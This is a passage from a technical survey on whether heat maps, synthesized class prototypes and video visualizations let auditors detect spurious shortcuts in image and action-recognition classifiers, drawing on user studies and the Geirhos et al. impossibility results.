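In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt checked whether images that triggered the fault got higher anomaly scores. For the networks with the spurious cue, they compared 40 ordinary photographs with 40 that had the class number in the corner. Across seven layers and four networks, 25 of the 28 AUCs for caricatures were between 0.40 and 0.60, the range chance would normally produce. Integrated Gradients did better, with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.85 for three of the four networks.

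Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so they regard a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as weak evidence for it. Real auditors lack such closely matched normal networks. They also have to think of the images that bring out a fault, which the researchers supplied in the second test.

### Why heat maps raise false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals: the hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background, which they call non-visible because people don't readily notice it. They added each signal to one class in a set of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs, and used their spurious score to confirm that the resulting models relied on it.

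They wanted to know whether an auditor who inspects ordinary images, without the signal, would see anything wrong. For a model $f$ and an image $x$, let $E_f(x)$ be the heat map, and let $S$ be a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. Their "cause-for-concern measure" compares a model that relies on the signal with a normal one:

$$\text{CCM}=S\big(E_{\text{spurious}}(x),\,E_{\text{normal}}(x)\big)$$

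A high value means that the two models' maps look alike, so the faulty model would not arouse suspicion. For the tag on hand X-rays, three of the four kinds of heat map had values of 0.35 to 0.39, and Guided Backpropagation had 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. The evidence is less clear than this suggests, because they class values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity. The maps did differ, but those of two normal models might differ just as much. Unlike the cause-for-concern measure, the anomaly score corrects for this.

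The false-alarm measure uses images $x^{+c}$ that contain the signal:

$$\text{FAM}=S\big(E_{\text{normal}}(x^{+c}),\,E_{\text{spurious}}(x^{+c})\big)$$

Here a high value means that the map for a normal model looks like the map for a model that relies on the signal. Adebayo and colleagues also compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the signal. The results for the tag on dog photographs were:

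| Heat map | Model that relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With the input gradient, the normal model's map matched the ideal map slightly better than the faulty model's did. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

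A likely reason is that a tag is a sharp, high-contrast object, and heat maps may mark such objects whether or not they affect the label. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) conclude from experiments with trained networks that these explanations depend more on how much a feature stands out than on how informative it is for the task.

The blurred background caused the opposite problem, with a similarity to the ideal map of only 0.13 to 0.35 even for models that relied on the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also tried ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate cues, so nobody has to name a cue. It isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

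### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to act as auditors. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw dog-breed classifiers, some normal and some reliant on a planted signal, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each for deployment. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing.

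Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three explanations. SmoothGrad is a heat map averaged over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as floppy ears, that someone has defined with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, normal model | Warning, faulty model |
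|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, none of the explanations led them to reject the faulty models. The median rating fell from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, a statistically significant drop. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, people who had no warning also rated the faulty models one point below the normal ones, which might indicate some suspicion. But a one-point gap is hard to interpret here, because people who got the warning but no explanation rated the faulty models one point above the normal ones.

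Only TCAV combined with a warning brought the median rating for the faulty models down to 2. TCAV tests only concepts that someone supplies, so it could confirm a suspected cue but not discover one. The ratings also don't show whether participants identified the cue, since someone might give a faulty model a 2 out of vague unease about its explanations.

### A program can see what people miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that explanations often contain evidence of a shortcut that people can't see. They first criticize the similarity measures. For a toy task, they made ideal heat maps, which marked the planted cue whenever they should, and heat maps of pure noise. The ideal maps scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure hardly distinguished them.

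Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a classifier:

1. Plant a cue, such as a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image, and train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that don't.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network produced it.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the *Explainer Divergence Score*, and 0.5 is chance.

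The idea comes from information theory. If $X_1$ and $X_0$ are the distributions of explanations from networks with and without the shortcut, an ideal classifier's average loss, measured in bits, is

$$\ell=1-D_{JS}(X_1,X_0)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. It can compare different explanation methods, whether they produce heat maps or lists of training images. Real classifiers usually fell short of the ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead of the loss.

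Heat maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on pictures of simple flat shapes, depending on the cue, and at least 0.987 on pictures of three-dimensional shapes. The classifier did almost as well on three-dimensional pictures from an unaffected class, which didn't contain the cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heat maps that would help a person, but they didn't test this with participants.

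These results show that information about the shortcut is present, but not that an auditor could find it without knowing what to look for. The classifier learned from 140 networks whose condition the researchers knew, and the test networks had the same planted cue. To build such a detector for baseball fields, an auditor would have to train many models with and without that shortcut, which requires already suspecting the field. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier relies on prior knowledge, and they did not test it on a new kind of cue.

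### What carries over to class prototypes

Part of the negative evidence probably doesn't apply to class prototypes. A heat map explains the model's answer for one image, so an auditor who never picks an X-ray with a tag will never see the map highlight one. A prototype search doesn't need an X-ray and can generate the tag itself. It also can't raise a false alarm by marking a tag that just happened to be in the image, as a heat map can.

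The caricature results are also an imperfect guide to how well prototypes would work. A caricature of a photograph without a class number is unlikely to contain one, but a prototype might well, because it is made by searching for the highest class score. Prototypes might also do better at revealing missing classes. A network trained without backpack images has learned only when to keep the "backpack" score low, so its prototype for that class would probably look wrong. This could happen even if, as Denain and Steinhardt suggest, removing one class barely changes a network's features because other classes share most of them.

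Other difficulties are likely to apply to prototypes too. Caricatures come from a similar search, and the caricature results show that synthesized images can look normal when a network has learned a shortcut. A theorem also shows that a function's maximum may reveal little about its other values. A prototype that shows the cue clearly still helps only if the auditor finds it odd. The people who judged the dog classifiers without a warning didn't reject the faulty ones, even when they had explanations to examine.

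### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent user studies haven't settled whether uninformed people notice shortcuts in prototypes. In *DEXTER*'s user study, 100 people rated the method's written reports on age classifiers for accuracy, clarity and interpretability. The average ratings were 4.20 and 4.10 out of 5 for the two classes of the gender-biased classifier, and 3.89 and 3.88 for the two classes of the balanced one. But the participants already knew about the bias in the training data, so the ratings show that they found the reports convincing, not that they could have discovered the bias from them. Görgün and colleagues gave participants a word and asked how well a synthesized image reflected it, which tests whether people can recognize a class once it is named.

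In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read about a wolf classifier that had learned to rely on snow, then marked suspicious concepts in a list of those a model used. For one of the two models, the researchers had deliberately added some potentially spurious concepts to the list. This task is closer to an audit than a quiz with one right answer, but the participants still knew what kind of fault to expect and chose from a list of candidates.

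*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) studies a tool that reports fairness statistics, not images. Of 70 job seekers and personnel staff, 42 correctly identified the most disadvantaged group for an attribute they chose. Success depended on how much people engaged with the tool, not on whether they understood it, and people felt they understood the tool when it looked familiar. If the same is true of prototypes, an auditor's confidence that they understand a clear, realistic picture would be poor evidence that they have interpreted it correctly.

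Simply comparing various inputs with a model's predictions may work better than using explanations. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* describes an experiment in which 240 people tried to identify which attributes a deliberately biased model used. Those who made this comparison did better than those who got concept-based explanations.

### Leaving the search to a program

Some newer methods don't depend on a person noticing anything, but even a method described as "discovery" may require the auditor to specify what to look for. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares heat maps from three networks: the one under audit, one that predicts a sensitive attribute such as a patient's sex, and one trained on data balanced for that attribute. Grouping the results shows where in the image the shortcut appears and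 which images it affects. But the auditor has to name the attribute before training the second and third networks.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a search that needs no human labels for cues. It maps how features inside a vision transformer influence one another, estimates reliance from the strength of each connection, and records which features tend to be active together. The search found graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird". Researchers had already reported both cues, so these examples show that the method can recover known shortcuts but not yet that it finds new ones.

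*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent that proposes an attribute a model might rely on, tests the idea against the model's behavior, and revises it if the results don't fit. The agent found previously unreported dependencies in existing models. Someone looking at a prototype has to find a cue strange to notice it, but the agent can test an ordinary-looking background as easily as a misplaced fork.

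## Why can a prototype misstate what a model relies on?

A prototype shows where a class score is high. To find a shortcut, an auditor also needs to know how the score changes when the scene appears without the action, or the action without the scene. Two models can have the same prototype and still respond to such clips in opposite ways.

### Two models with the same prototype

Suppose that only two properties of a clip matter. The action strength $a$ runs from 0 (nobody swings a bat) to 1 (a clear swing), and the scene strength $s$ runs from 0 (no field) to 1 (an unmistakable ballpark). Two models compute their scores for "playing baseball" as

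$$f_1=0.9a+0.1s,\qquad f_2=0.1a+0.9s$$

The first model relies mostly on the action and the second mostly on the scene. More of either property always raises the score, so both models give their highest score to a clear swing in a ballpark:

| Clip | $a$ | $s$ | Action model | Scene model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in a ballpark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Violinist in a ballpark | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
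| Swing in a living room | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Violinist in a living room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Searching for the highest score returns the clip in the top row for both models, and searching for the lowest returns the clip in the bottom row for both. Only the two middle rows distinguish the models, and neither search returns them.

Now add a regularizer in the form of a budget, $a^2+s^2\le 1$, so that a clip can't have both properties at full strength. For a score $w_a a+w_s s$ with positive weights, the best clip within the budget has the same proportions as the weights:

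$$(a^*,s^*)=\frac{(w_a,\,w_s)}{\sqrt{w_a^2+w_s^2}}$$

The action model's prototype is now about (0.99, 0.11), a swing with a trace of a field, and the scene model's is about (0.11, 0.99), the reverse. The regularizer has made the difference between the models visible without changing the models themselves.

A different limit could mislead the auditor. Suppose the limit weights action nine times as heavily as scene, so that $9a^2+s^2\le 1$. In the action model's prototype, $a$ and $s$ are then both about 0.32, as if the model relied equally on action and scene. The total variation penalty could have this kind of effect, because it penalizes a thin bat more than a plain lawn.

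Even an equal budget works only because these scores are simple weighted sums. A model that averages the two properties, $(a+s)/2$, and one that multiplies them, $a\cdot s$, both have their prototype at about (0.71, 0.71) under the budget $a^2+s^2\le 1$. But the violinist in the ballpark gets 0.5 from the first model and 0 from the second, because the product is zero when the action is absent. A real network combines thousands of properties in ways that are not simple sums, and the auditor doesn't know how heavily the regularizer penalizes each one.

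### What can an auditor infer from a maximum?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved that this problem is very general. They treat a score as a function $f$ of the input, with all values scaled between 0 and 1. A visualization consists of the lowest-scoring input, the highest-scoring input and their scores. A *decoder* is any rule, including a person's judgment, that uses this information to predict $f(x)$ for every other input $x$.

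They consider three meanings of "predict". The strictest requires the exact value of $f(x)$, the next allows a set error, and the weakest requires only knowing whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Whether a decoder can guarantee any of these depends on what the auditor already knows about the function:

| What the auditor knows about the score | Exact value | Within a set error | Closer to maximum or minimum |
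|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It comes from a neural network | No | No | No |
| It comes from a network trained to minimize average error | No | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate (Lipschitz) | No | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of linear pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No | No |
| It never reverses direction (monotonic) | No | No | No |
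| It never curves downward (convex) | No | No | No |
| It is linear, with several input values (affine) | No | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that for any decoder and nearly any function of that kind, another function of the same kind has the same visualization but defeats the decoder. An auditor who ignores the pictures and always guesses halfway between the two scores is never wrong by more than half the range. For black boxes, neural networks, piecewise affine functions and monotonic functions, no decoder $D$ can guarantee anything better, because some function $f'$ with the same visualization satisfies

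$$\max_x\,|f'(x)-D(x)|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

For convex functions, the corresponding bound is a quarter of the range.

The two baseball models are a mild case, since both are monotonic and affine. One scores the violinist in the ballpark at 0.1 and the other at 0.9, and the auditor doesn't know which model produced the visualization. The safest guess is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 either way. The auditor can't even make the weakest kind of prediction, whether the score is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

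The proof uses a more extreme pair. In baseball terms, let $x$ be the share of the frame that the field fills. The first model's score stays at 0 until the field fills half the frame, then climbs steadily to 1. The second model's score climbs steadily to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. Both score 0 with no field and 1 when the field fills the frame, so the visualizations can be identical. But when the field fills half the frame, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. A large enough neural network can compute either function exactly.

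For linear scores, Geirhos and colleagues trace the problem to the limits on the input values. Without those limits, the best search direction would be proportional to the weights. They add that a regularizer could also make the score predictable, as the budget did for the baseball models. Making more prototypes doesn't solve the general problem, because two simple functions can share five or ten local maxima and still differ a short distance away.

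These worst-case results show that a function with the same visualization and different behavior exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, though they leave open how often training leads to them. The theorems also concern the error at the single worst input, which could be an image no camera would record. So they rule out a guarantee that prototypes are accurate, but they don't show that prototypes usually mislead.

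Tagade and Rumbelow answer that a test set offers no guarantee either, since two models with identical results could still differ on some future input. That is true, but a test set can support a statistical estimate. If an auditor draws 1,000 clips at random, the measured accuracy will usually be within about three percentage points of the accuracy on all clips from the same source. The auditor can't calculate such a margin for a prototype, because it isn't a random sample.

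The theory also suggests that simpler functions should be easier to understand from their visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), an older convolutional network. They measured how sharply searches that started from photographs changed direction between steps, and compared this with how well people had understood each unit. People did better on units whose searches started out straighter, with a rank correlation of -0.36 between the angle and their scores. Later steps did not contribute to this result, and the search's overall distance from a straight line had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

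### Do prototypes and photographs activate the same units?

A theorem about worst cases doesn't show whether an ordinary network's prototypes are misleading, so Geirhos and colleagues devised a way to test them. If a prototype for "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same internal units as photographs of cats.

They randomly chose ten ImageNet classes and used the method of Olah and colleagues to synthesize ten images per class from Inception-V1. For each layer, they compared the activations from two inputs using Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the activations for each input and measures how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. They then rescaled the results:

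$$\text{path similarity}=\frac{r_{\text{prototype}}-r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{prototype}}$ compares prototypes with photographs of their class, $r_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs within a class, and $r_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs from different classes. A path similarity of 1 means that a prototype resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs from other classes do.

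The path similarity was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a synthesized cat had about as much in common with real cats in those layers as a photograph of a pizza or an airplane did. The similarity rose only in the last third of the network, near the class scores that the search had maximized.

An ordinary change of subject doesn't explain why prototypes fail this check. Geirhos and colleagues also tested two other collections of photographs, one of which, NINCO, contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, NINCO photographs of the same kind of object were much more similar to one another than the prototypes were to ImageNet photographs. However, prototypes may simply be much further from normal photographs than NINCO is.

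In an audit, a green texture in the baseball prototype may therefore raise the score through units that real grass barely activates. The auditor would recognize the texture as grass, but the model might not respond similarly to a real lawn. The low similarity in early layers matters less, because these layers respond to edges and simple textures, which can differ between two pictures of the same thing. Geirhos and colleagues accept such differences but argue that the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, should match.

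They recommend using visualizations to explore a model, not to confirm a conclusion about it, and always combining them with other evidence, such as real images. They also show that whoever controls a model can make its visualizations misleading, so an outside auditor can't rely on visualizations alone.

### A reply with more natural prototypes

Tagade and Rumbelow designed Prototype Generation partly to answer this criticism. They synthesized prototypes for 11 randomly chosen classes in two networks, one of them the network that Geirhos and colleagues had tested. They then compared each prototype's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class. The table gives the rank correlation, averaged over all layers:

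| Input compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The prototypes were closer to the class average than the photographs were, averaging about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for Inception-V1 on a scale where 0 stands for another class and 1 for the same class. The improvement over the older method was large in the three examples that Tagade and Rumbelow show for ResNet-18. Similarity rose from 0.33 to 0.61 for "mosquito net", from 0.22 to 0.53 for "Alaskan malamute", and from 0.31 to 0.54 for "flute". This is good evidence that synthesized images can avoid the original failure.

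However, Tagade and Rumbelow chose the method's transformations by their similarity score on the goldfish class, so the method was designed to do well on this measure. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, and the settings also worked on Inception-V1, so they generalize beyond the class used to choose them. But a high score is weaker evidence of anything beyond the measure itself when researchers chose the settings to raise that score.

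The comparison also differs from the original one. Geirhos and colleagues compared inputs with individual photographs, while Tagade and Rumbelow compared them with an average, which favors inputs without unusual details. Suppose the activations for each photograph combine a pattern shared by the whole class, with a variance of 1, and individual variation with a variance of 3. The ordinary correlation between a photograph and the class average is then

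$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3}}=0.50$$

Two photographs would have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other. An input with the same shared pattern as the photographs but a fifth less individual variation would score 0.54 on this measure, so a prototype could beat real photographs just by being less distinctive. That fits Tagade and Rumbelow's definition of a prototype, which is supposed to combine the typical features of a class, but it doesn't show which of those features affect the class score.

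Averaging over layers also hides a lot of detail. Tagade and Rumbelow set a stricter condition, that in every layer a prototype should be at least as similar to the class average as any individual photograph. By their count, this held in 57 percent of ResNet-18's layers and 66 percent of Inception-V1's. Through most of each network, the raw similarities for prototypes, same-class photographs and other photographs were close together, so rescaling magnifies small differences. If the similarities for same-class and different-class photographs differ by only 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the prototype's similarity moves its rescaled figure by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the difference was below 0.01, but their results are also sensitive to small changes in similarity.

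More seriously, a prototype can pass the check and still conceal a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass. That picture would activate much the same units as the training photographs, so it would pass the check. They therefore describe the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualization.

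The same applies to the two baseball models. Real baseball clips usually contain both a swing and a field, so they lie near (1, 1). A constraint that pulls the prototype toward typical clips therefore also pulls it toward the one point where the models give the same score. To tell the models apart, the auditor needs an input with one of these features but not the other, such as a field with no players. Making prototypes more natural can thus make them easier to recognize but less useful for finding the shortcut.

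The concern is greater for VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, which can reproduce a lawn from the real images it matches. When they plotted late-layer activations for five dog breeds, VITAL's images fell at the centers of the clusters of real photographs, while the Fourier images all landed on a single point away from every cluster. VITAL would probably score well on a path similarity check, but a high score wouldn't show whether the lawn affects the class score.

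Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to describe synthesized images in their own words, then measured how close each description was to the class name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. This result shows that people could tell what class a picture represented, but not that they could tell which cue the model relied on.

### Photographs helped people more

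Before synthesizing a prototype, an auditor could look at the real images with the highest scores. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit of Inception-V1 and nine that activated it very little. Participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

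In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthesized images and 92 percent with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were right 72 percent of the time with synthesized images and 91 percent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing units known for clear visualizations made no significant difference.

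The test set an easier task than an audit would. It used units inside the network rather than class scores, and the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of activation. Borowski and colleagues used only Olah and colleagues' method, so newer methods might do better.

Participants could also reach the right answer by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with photographs but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People were still right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, apparently because the weakly activating examples helped them rule out the wrong photograph. Scores from such tests therefore overstate how well people understand what a unit responds to.

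However, elimination probably doesn't explain why people did better with photographs. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, people were right 73 percent of the time with a photograph and about 64 percent with a synthesized image.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the comparison to nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Photographs helped people more than synthesized images did for every network, even one whose training to resist adversarial examples had made its synthesized images more useful. People who saw photographs answered correctly about 80 percent of the time.

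The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most strongly activating test photographs with ones near the 99th percentile of activation, and the most weakly activating with similarly less extreme ones. Accuracy with synthesized images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. This is close to what we would expect from the theorems, because seeing a unit's maximum didn't help people predict its response even to other images that activated it strongly. Most of the footage given to a baseball model would be even further from the maximum.

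Synthesis might still have an advantage for finding shortcuts. Olah and colleagues argued, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the lawn mower, that optimization separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering parts of photographs.

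They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a gray or colored square over a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other reduced it as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. Each group saw a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
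|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesized | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66 to 67% |

The figure for synthesized images includes scores from two of the researchers, and lay participants alone scored 67 percent. Synthesized images helped a little, but no more than the photographs they were supposed to improve on. Photographs had no clear advantage either, which limits the conclusion from the earlier experiments. Photographs seem better for recognizing what activates a unit, but not for working out which part of an image activates it.

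An auditor of the baseball model faces that second task. The highest-scoring real clips would probably show batters on fields for both the action model and the scene model, just as the prototypes do. Real images avoid the artifacts of synthesis, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that their theoretical argument also applies to explanations based on the highest-scoring real images.

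## What do synthesized videos show about action recognition models?

When a classifier takes video, the search for a high class score produces a clip instead of a picture, so the program can change how things move as well as what they look like. Eight color frames of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 1.2 million numbers, which leaves even more room for meaningless patterns than a single image does. The time dimension matters for an audit because the intended feature of "playing baseball" is a movement, such as a swing, which a picture can't show even if it includes a bat, a batter's stance and a field.

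*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* optimized one still image and repeated it to fill the video model's 64 frames, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 32. The strongest predicted response was in a brain area that normally responds to motion, and the images optimized for that area had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. A strong predicted response to motion cues therefore doesn't require movement. An auditor could test an action recognition model by comparing its scores for still and moving clips. If a repeated still image of a ballpark scores about as high for "playing baseball" as the best moving clip the search can find, the model doesn't need movement to give that label.

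### A model that ignored the order of frames

The clearest success with synthesized video dates from 2016, when Nguyen and colleagues studied a model called LRCN. It runs a convolutional network on each frame and passes the results in sequence to a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at each step. This means LRCN could have used the order of the frames. It was trained on UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips of 101 human actions. The researchers used their image generator to synthesize a 160-frame clip for each action.

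The synthesized clips looked sensible, but the frames did not flow into one another. Nguyen and colleagues took this to mean that the model did not use frame order. To check, they shuffled all the frames of a real video. The model's decision did not change substantially.

A simple case shows why jumpy clips are a clue. Suppose a model scores each of $T$ frames separately and averages the results:

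$$z_k(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_k(x_t)$$

Rearranging the frames leaves this score unchanged, so placing similar frames next to each other does not raise it. But without the shuffling test, a jumpy clip is weak evidence that the model ignores frame order. The generator produced still images and did not favor smooth transitions, so a model that did use frame order might also have produced jumps, just as classifiers trained on smooth photographs often produce noisy prototypes. The shuffling test is much more direct, although Nguyen and colleagues give no figures for it and mention only "a real video".

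This is still a good example of synthesized clips suggesting a fault and real footage then supporting it. A model that ignores frame order can't use the direction or timing of a swing, but it could rely on the batter's stance, the bat or the field. Shuffling the frames doesn't show which of these the model uses, so the fault doesn't establish scene bias.

Newer video models still differ in how much they retain about the order of events. In *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), simple classifiers used the internal features of several models to judge whether a clip was playing forward or backward. They were right 80.8 percent of the time with V-JEPA, 65.1 percent with VideoMAE and 56.9 percent with ViCLIP, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But an action classifier built on V-JEPA could ignore this information.

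### Separate prototypes for appearance and motion

*What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues, 2018) synthesized inputs for a two-stream model, also trained on UCF-101. One stream receives color images, and the other receives *optical flow*, which records how far each point moves horizontally and vertically between frames. A later layer combines the two streams. The researchers started both inputs from noise and avoided image generators because they wanted the result to depend only on the network they were inspecting.

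They extended the total variation penalty to time:

$$R_{TV}(x)=\sum\Big[\kappa\big((\nabla_x x)^2+(\nabla_y x)^2\big)+\chi(\nabla_t x)^2\Big]$$

The sum runs over all positions, frames and channels. The number $\kappa$ controls smoothness within a frame, and $\chi$ controls smoothness between consecutive frames. Setting $\chi=10$ favors slow changes, while $\chi=0$ allows motion of any speed.

The class prototypes mostly showed features that belong to the action:

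| Class | Appearance | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Archery | A long, curved bow | The shot |
| Baby crawling | Parts of a baby's face | Moving arms and head |
| Playing flute | Eyes and arms | Arms moving below the flute |
| Clean and jerk | Barbells and heads | Pressing or balancing the weight |

Keeping the streams apart should help an auditor of the baseball model, because optical flow can't contain the color of a lawn. Flow still carries some information about the scene, since a camera panning across a ballpark makes the whole background move.

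The prototypes also depended on the chosen speed. For clean and jerk, the motion input showed the lifter pressing the weight when $\chi=0$ and balancing it when $\chi=10$. The prototype for an internal unit that seemed to respond to tabla playing showed a drum, hands and rapid oscillation when the motion was unconstrained. With strong smoothing, it showed a skin-colored patch moving sideways, perhaps the drummer's head. Someone who saw only one of these versions could easily misjudge what the unit responds to.

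An auditor also cannot judge the relative importance of appearance and motion from the pictures. Feichtenhofer and colleagues penalized the two inputs separately, with a smoothness penalty ten times as heavy for motion. They also rescaled each visualization to fill the available range of values, so a faint movement could look as vivid as a strong one.

They used the prototypes to explain some of the model's mistakes. The model labeled 15 percent of the cello videos "playing violin", and the prototypes for these two classes differed mainly in the angle of the instrument. In the misclassified videos, the angle was less distinctive. The model also often confused brushing teeth with shaving. Both prototypes showed a straight object moving near a face, without the details that distinguish a toothbrush from a razor.

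The model recognized over 90 percent of the test clips of people applying eye makeup and lipstick, but it may have relied on a shortcut. The eyes moved in the lipstick prototype and stayed still in the eye makeup prototype, which Feichtenhofer and colleagues suspected was a quirk of the dataset. People usually hold their eyes still to put makeup on them, so the cue isn't arbitrary, but they may also do so while applying lipstick. The researchers did not test lipstick clips with still eyes, so the shortcut is unconfirmed. The example suggests that a video shortcut can be a movement, which swapping backgrounds would not expose.

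### How LEAPS synthesizes a clip

Many newer models process space and time together instead of in separate streams. *Leaping Into Memories* (Stergiou and Deligiannis, 2023) introduced LEAPS, a method for synthesizing videos from such models. LEAPS starts with eight frames of noise and adjusts them to produce internal activations similar to those from a real clip of the chosen action, called the stimulus. The researchers call this priming.

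For a synthesized clip $x$ and a stimulus $v$, the priming loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{prim}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l\, d\big(\mu(z^l(x)),\,\mu(z^l(v))\big)$$

Here $z^l$ stands for the activations in layer $l$, and $\mu$ averages each feature over all positions and frames. The function $d$ compares the two vectors of averages by both length and direction. Averaging discards where and when a feature occurred, so the program might detect a grassy texture but not its position at the bottom of the frame. The weight $\lambda_l$ is largest in the first layer, where it ranges from 0.625 to 1 depending on the model, and falls to between 0.1 and 0.3 in the last.

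A coherence term controls how the clip changes over time. For the last layer's activations at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, let $D=\|z^L(x)_{t_1}-z^L(x)_{t_2}\|_1$. Then

$$R_{coh}=\begin{cases}D & \text{if the times are consecutive}\\ \max(0,\,1-D) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This makes neighboring moments more similar and distant ones less similar. Stergiou and Deligiannis also tried applying the term to every layer, but the resulting clips showed hardly any motion.

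The diversity term $R_{feat}$ is meant to bring in features that the stimulus lacks. It is DeepInversion's penalty on batch-normalization statistics. LEAPS takes these statistics from a second action recognition model, the *verifier*, so the inspected model doesn't need batch normalization. The complete loss for class $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p_y(x)+\mathcal{L}_{prim}+r\,(R_{coh}+R_{feat})$$

where $r$ sets the strength of the two added terms. The program lowers this loss in 2,000 steps. On a 3D ResNet-50, each step takes about two seconds, so one clip needs a little over an hour.

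Stergiou and Deligiannis applied LEAPS to 16 models, all trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of clips covering 400 actions. Seven were convolutional: 3D, (2+1)D and CSN versions of ResNet-50, and four sizes of X3D. The other nine were TimeSformer, three sizes of Video Swin, two of MViTv2, one rev-MViT and two of UniFormerv2, which all use attention. The table gives results for three of the 16. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of clips that the inspected model assigned to the intended class, and the second is the percentage for the verifier:

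| Method | 3D ResNet-50 | X3D-M | Video Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximization | 41.4 / 5.8 | 33.2 / 5.6 | 25.6 / 2.2 |
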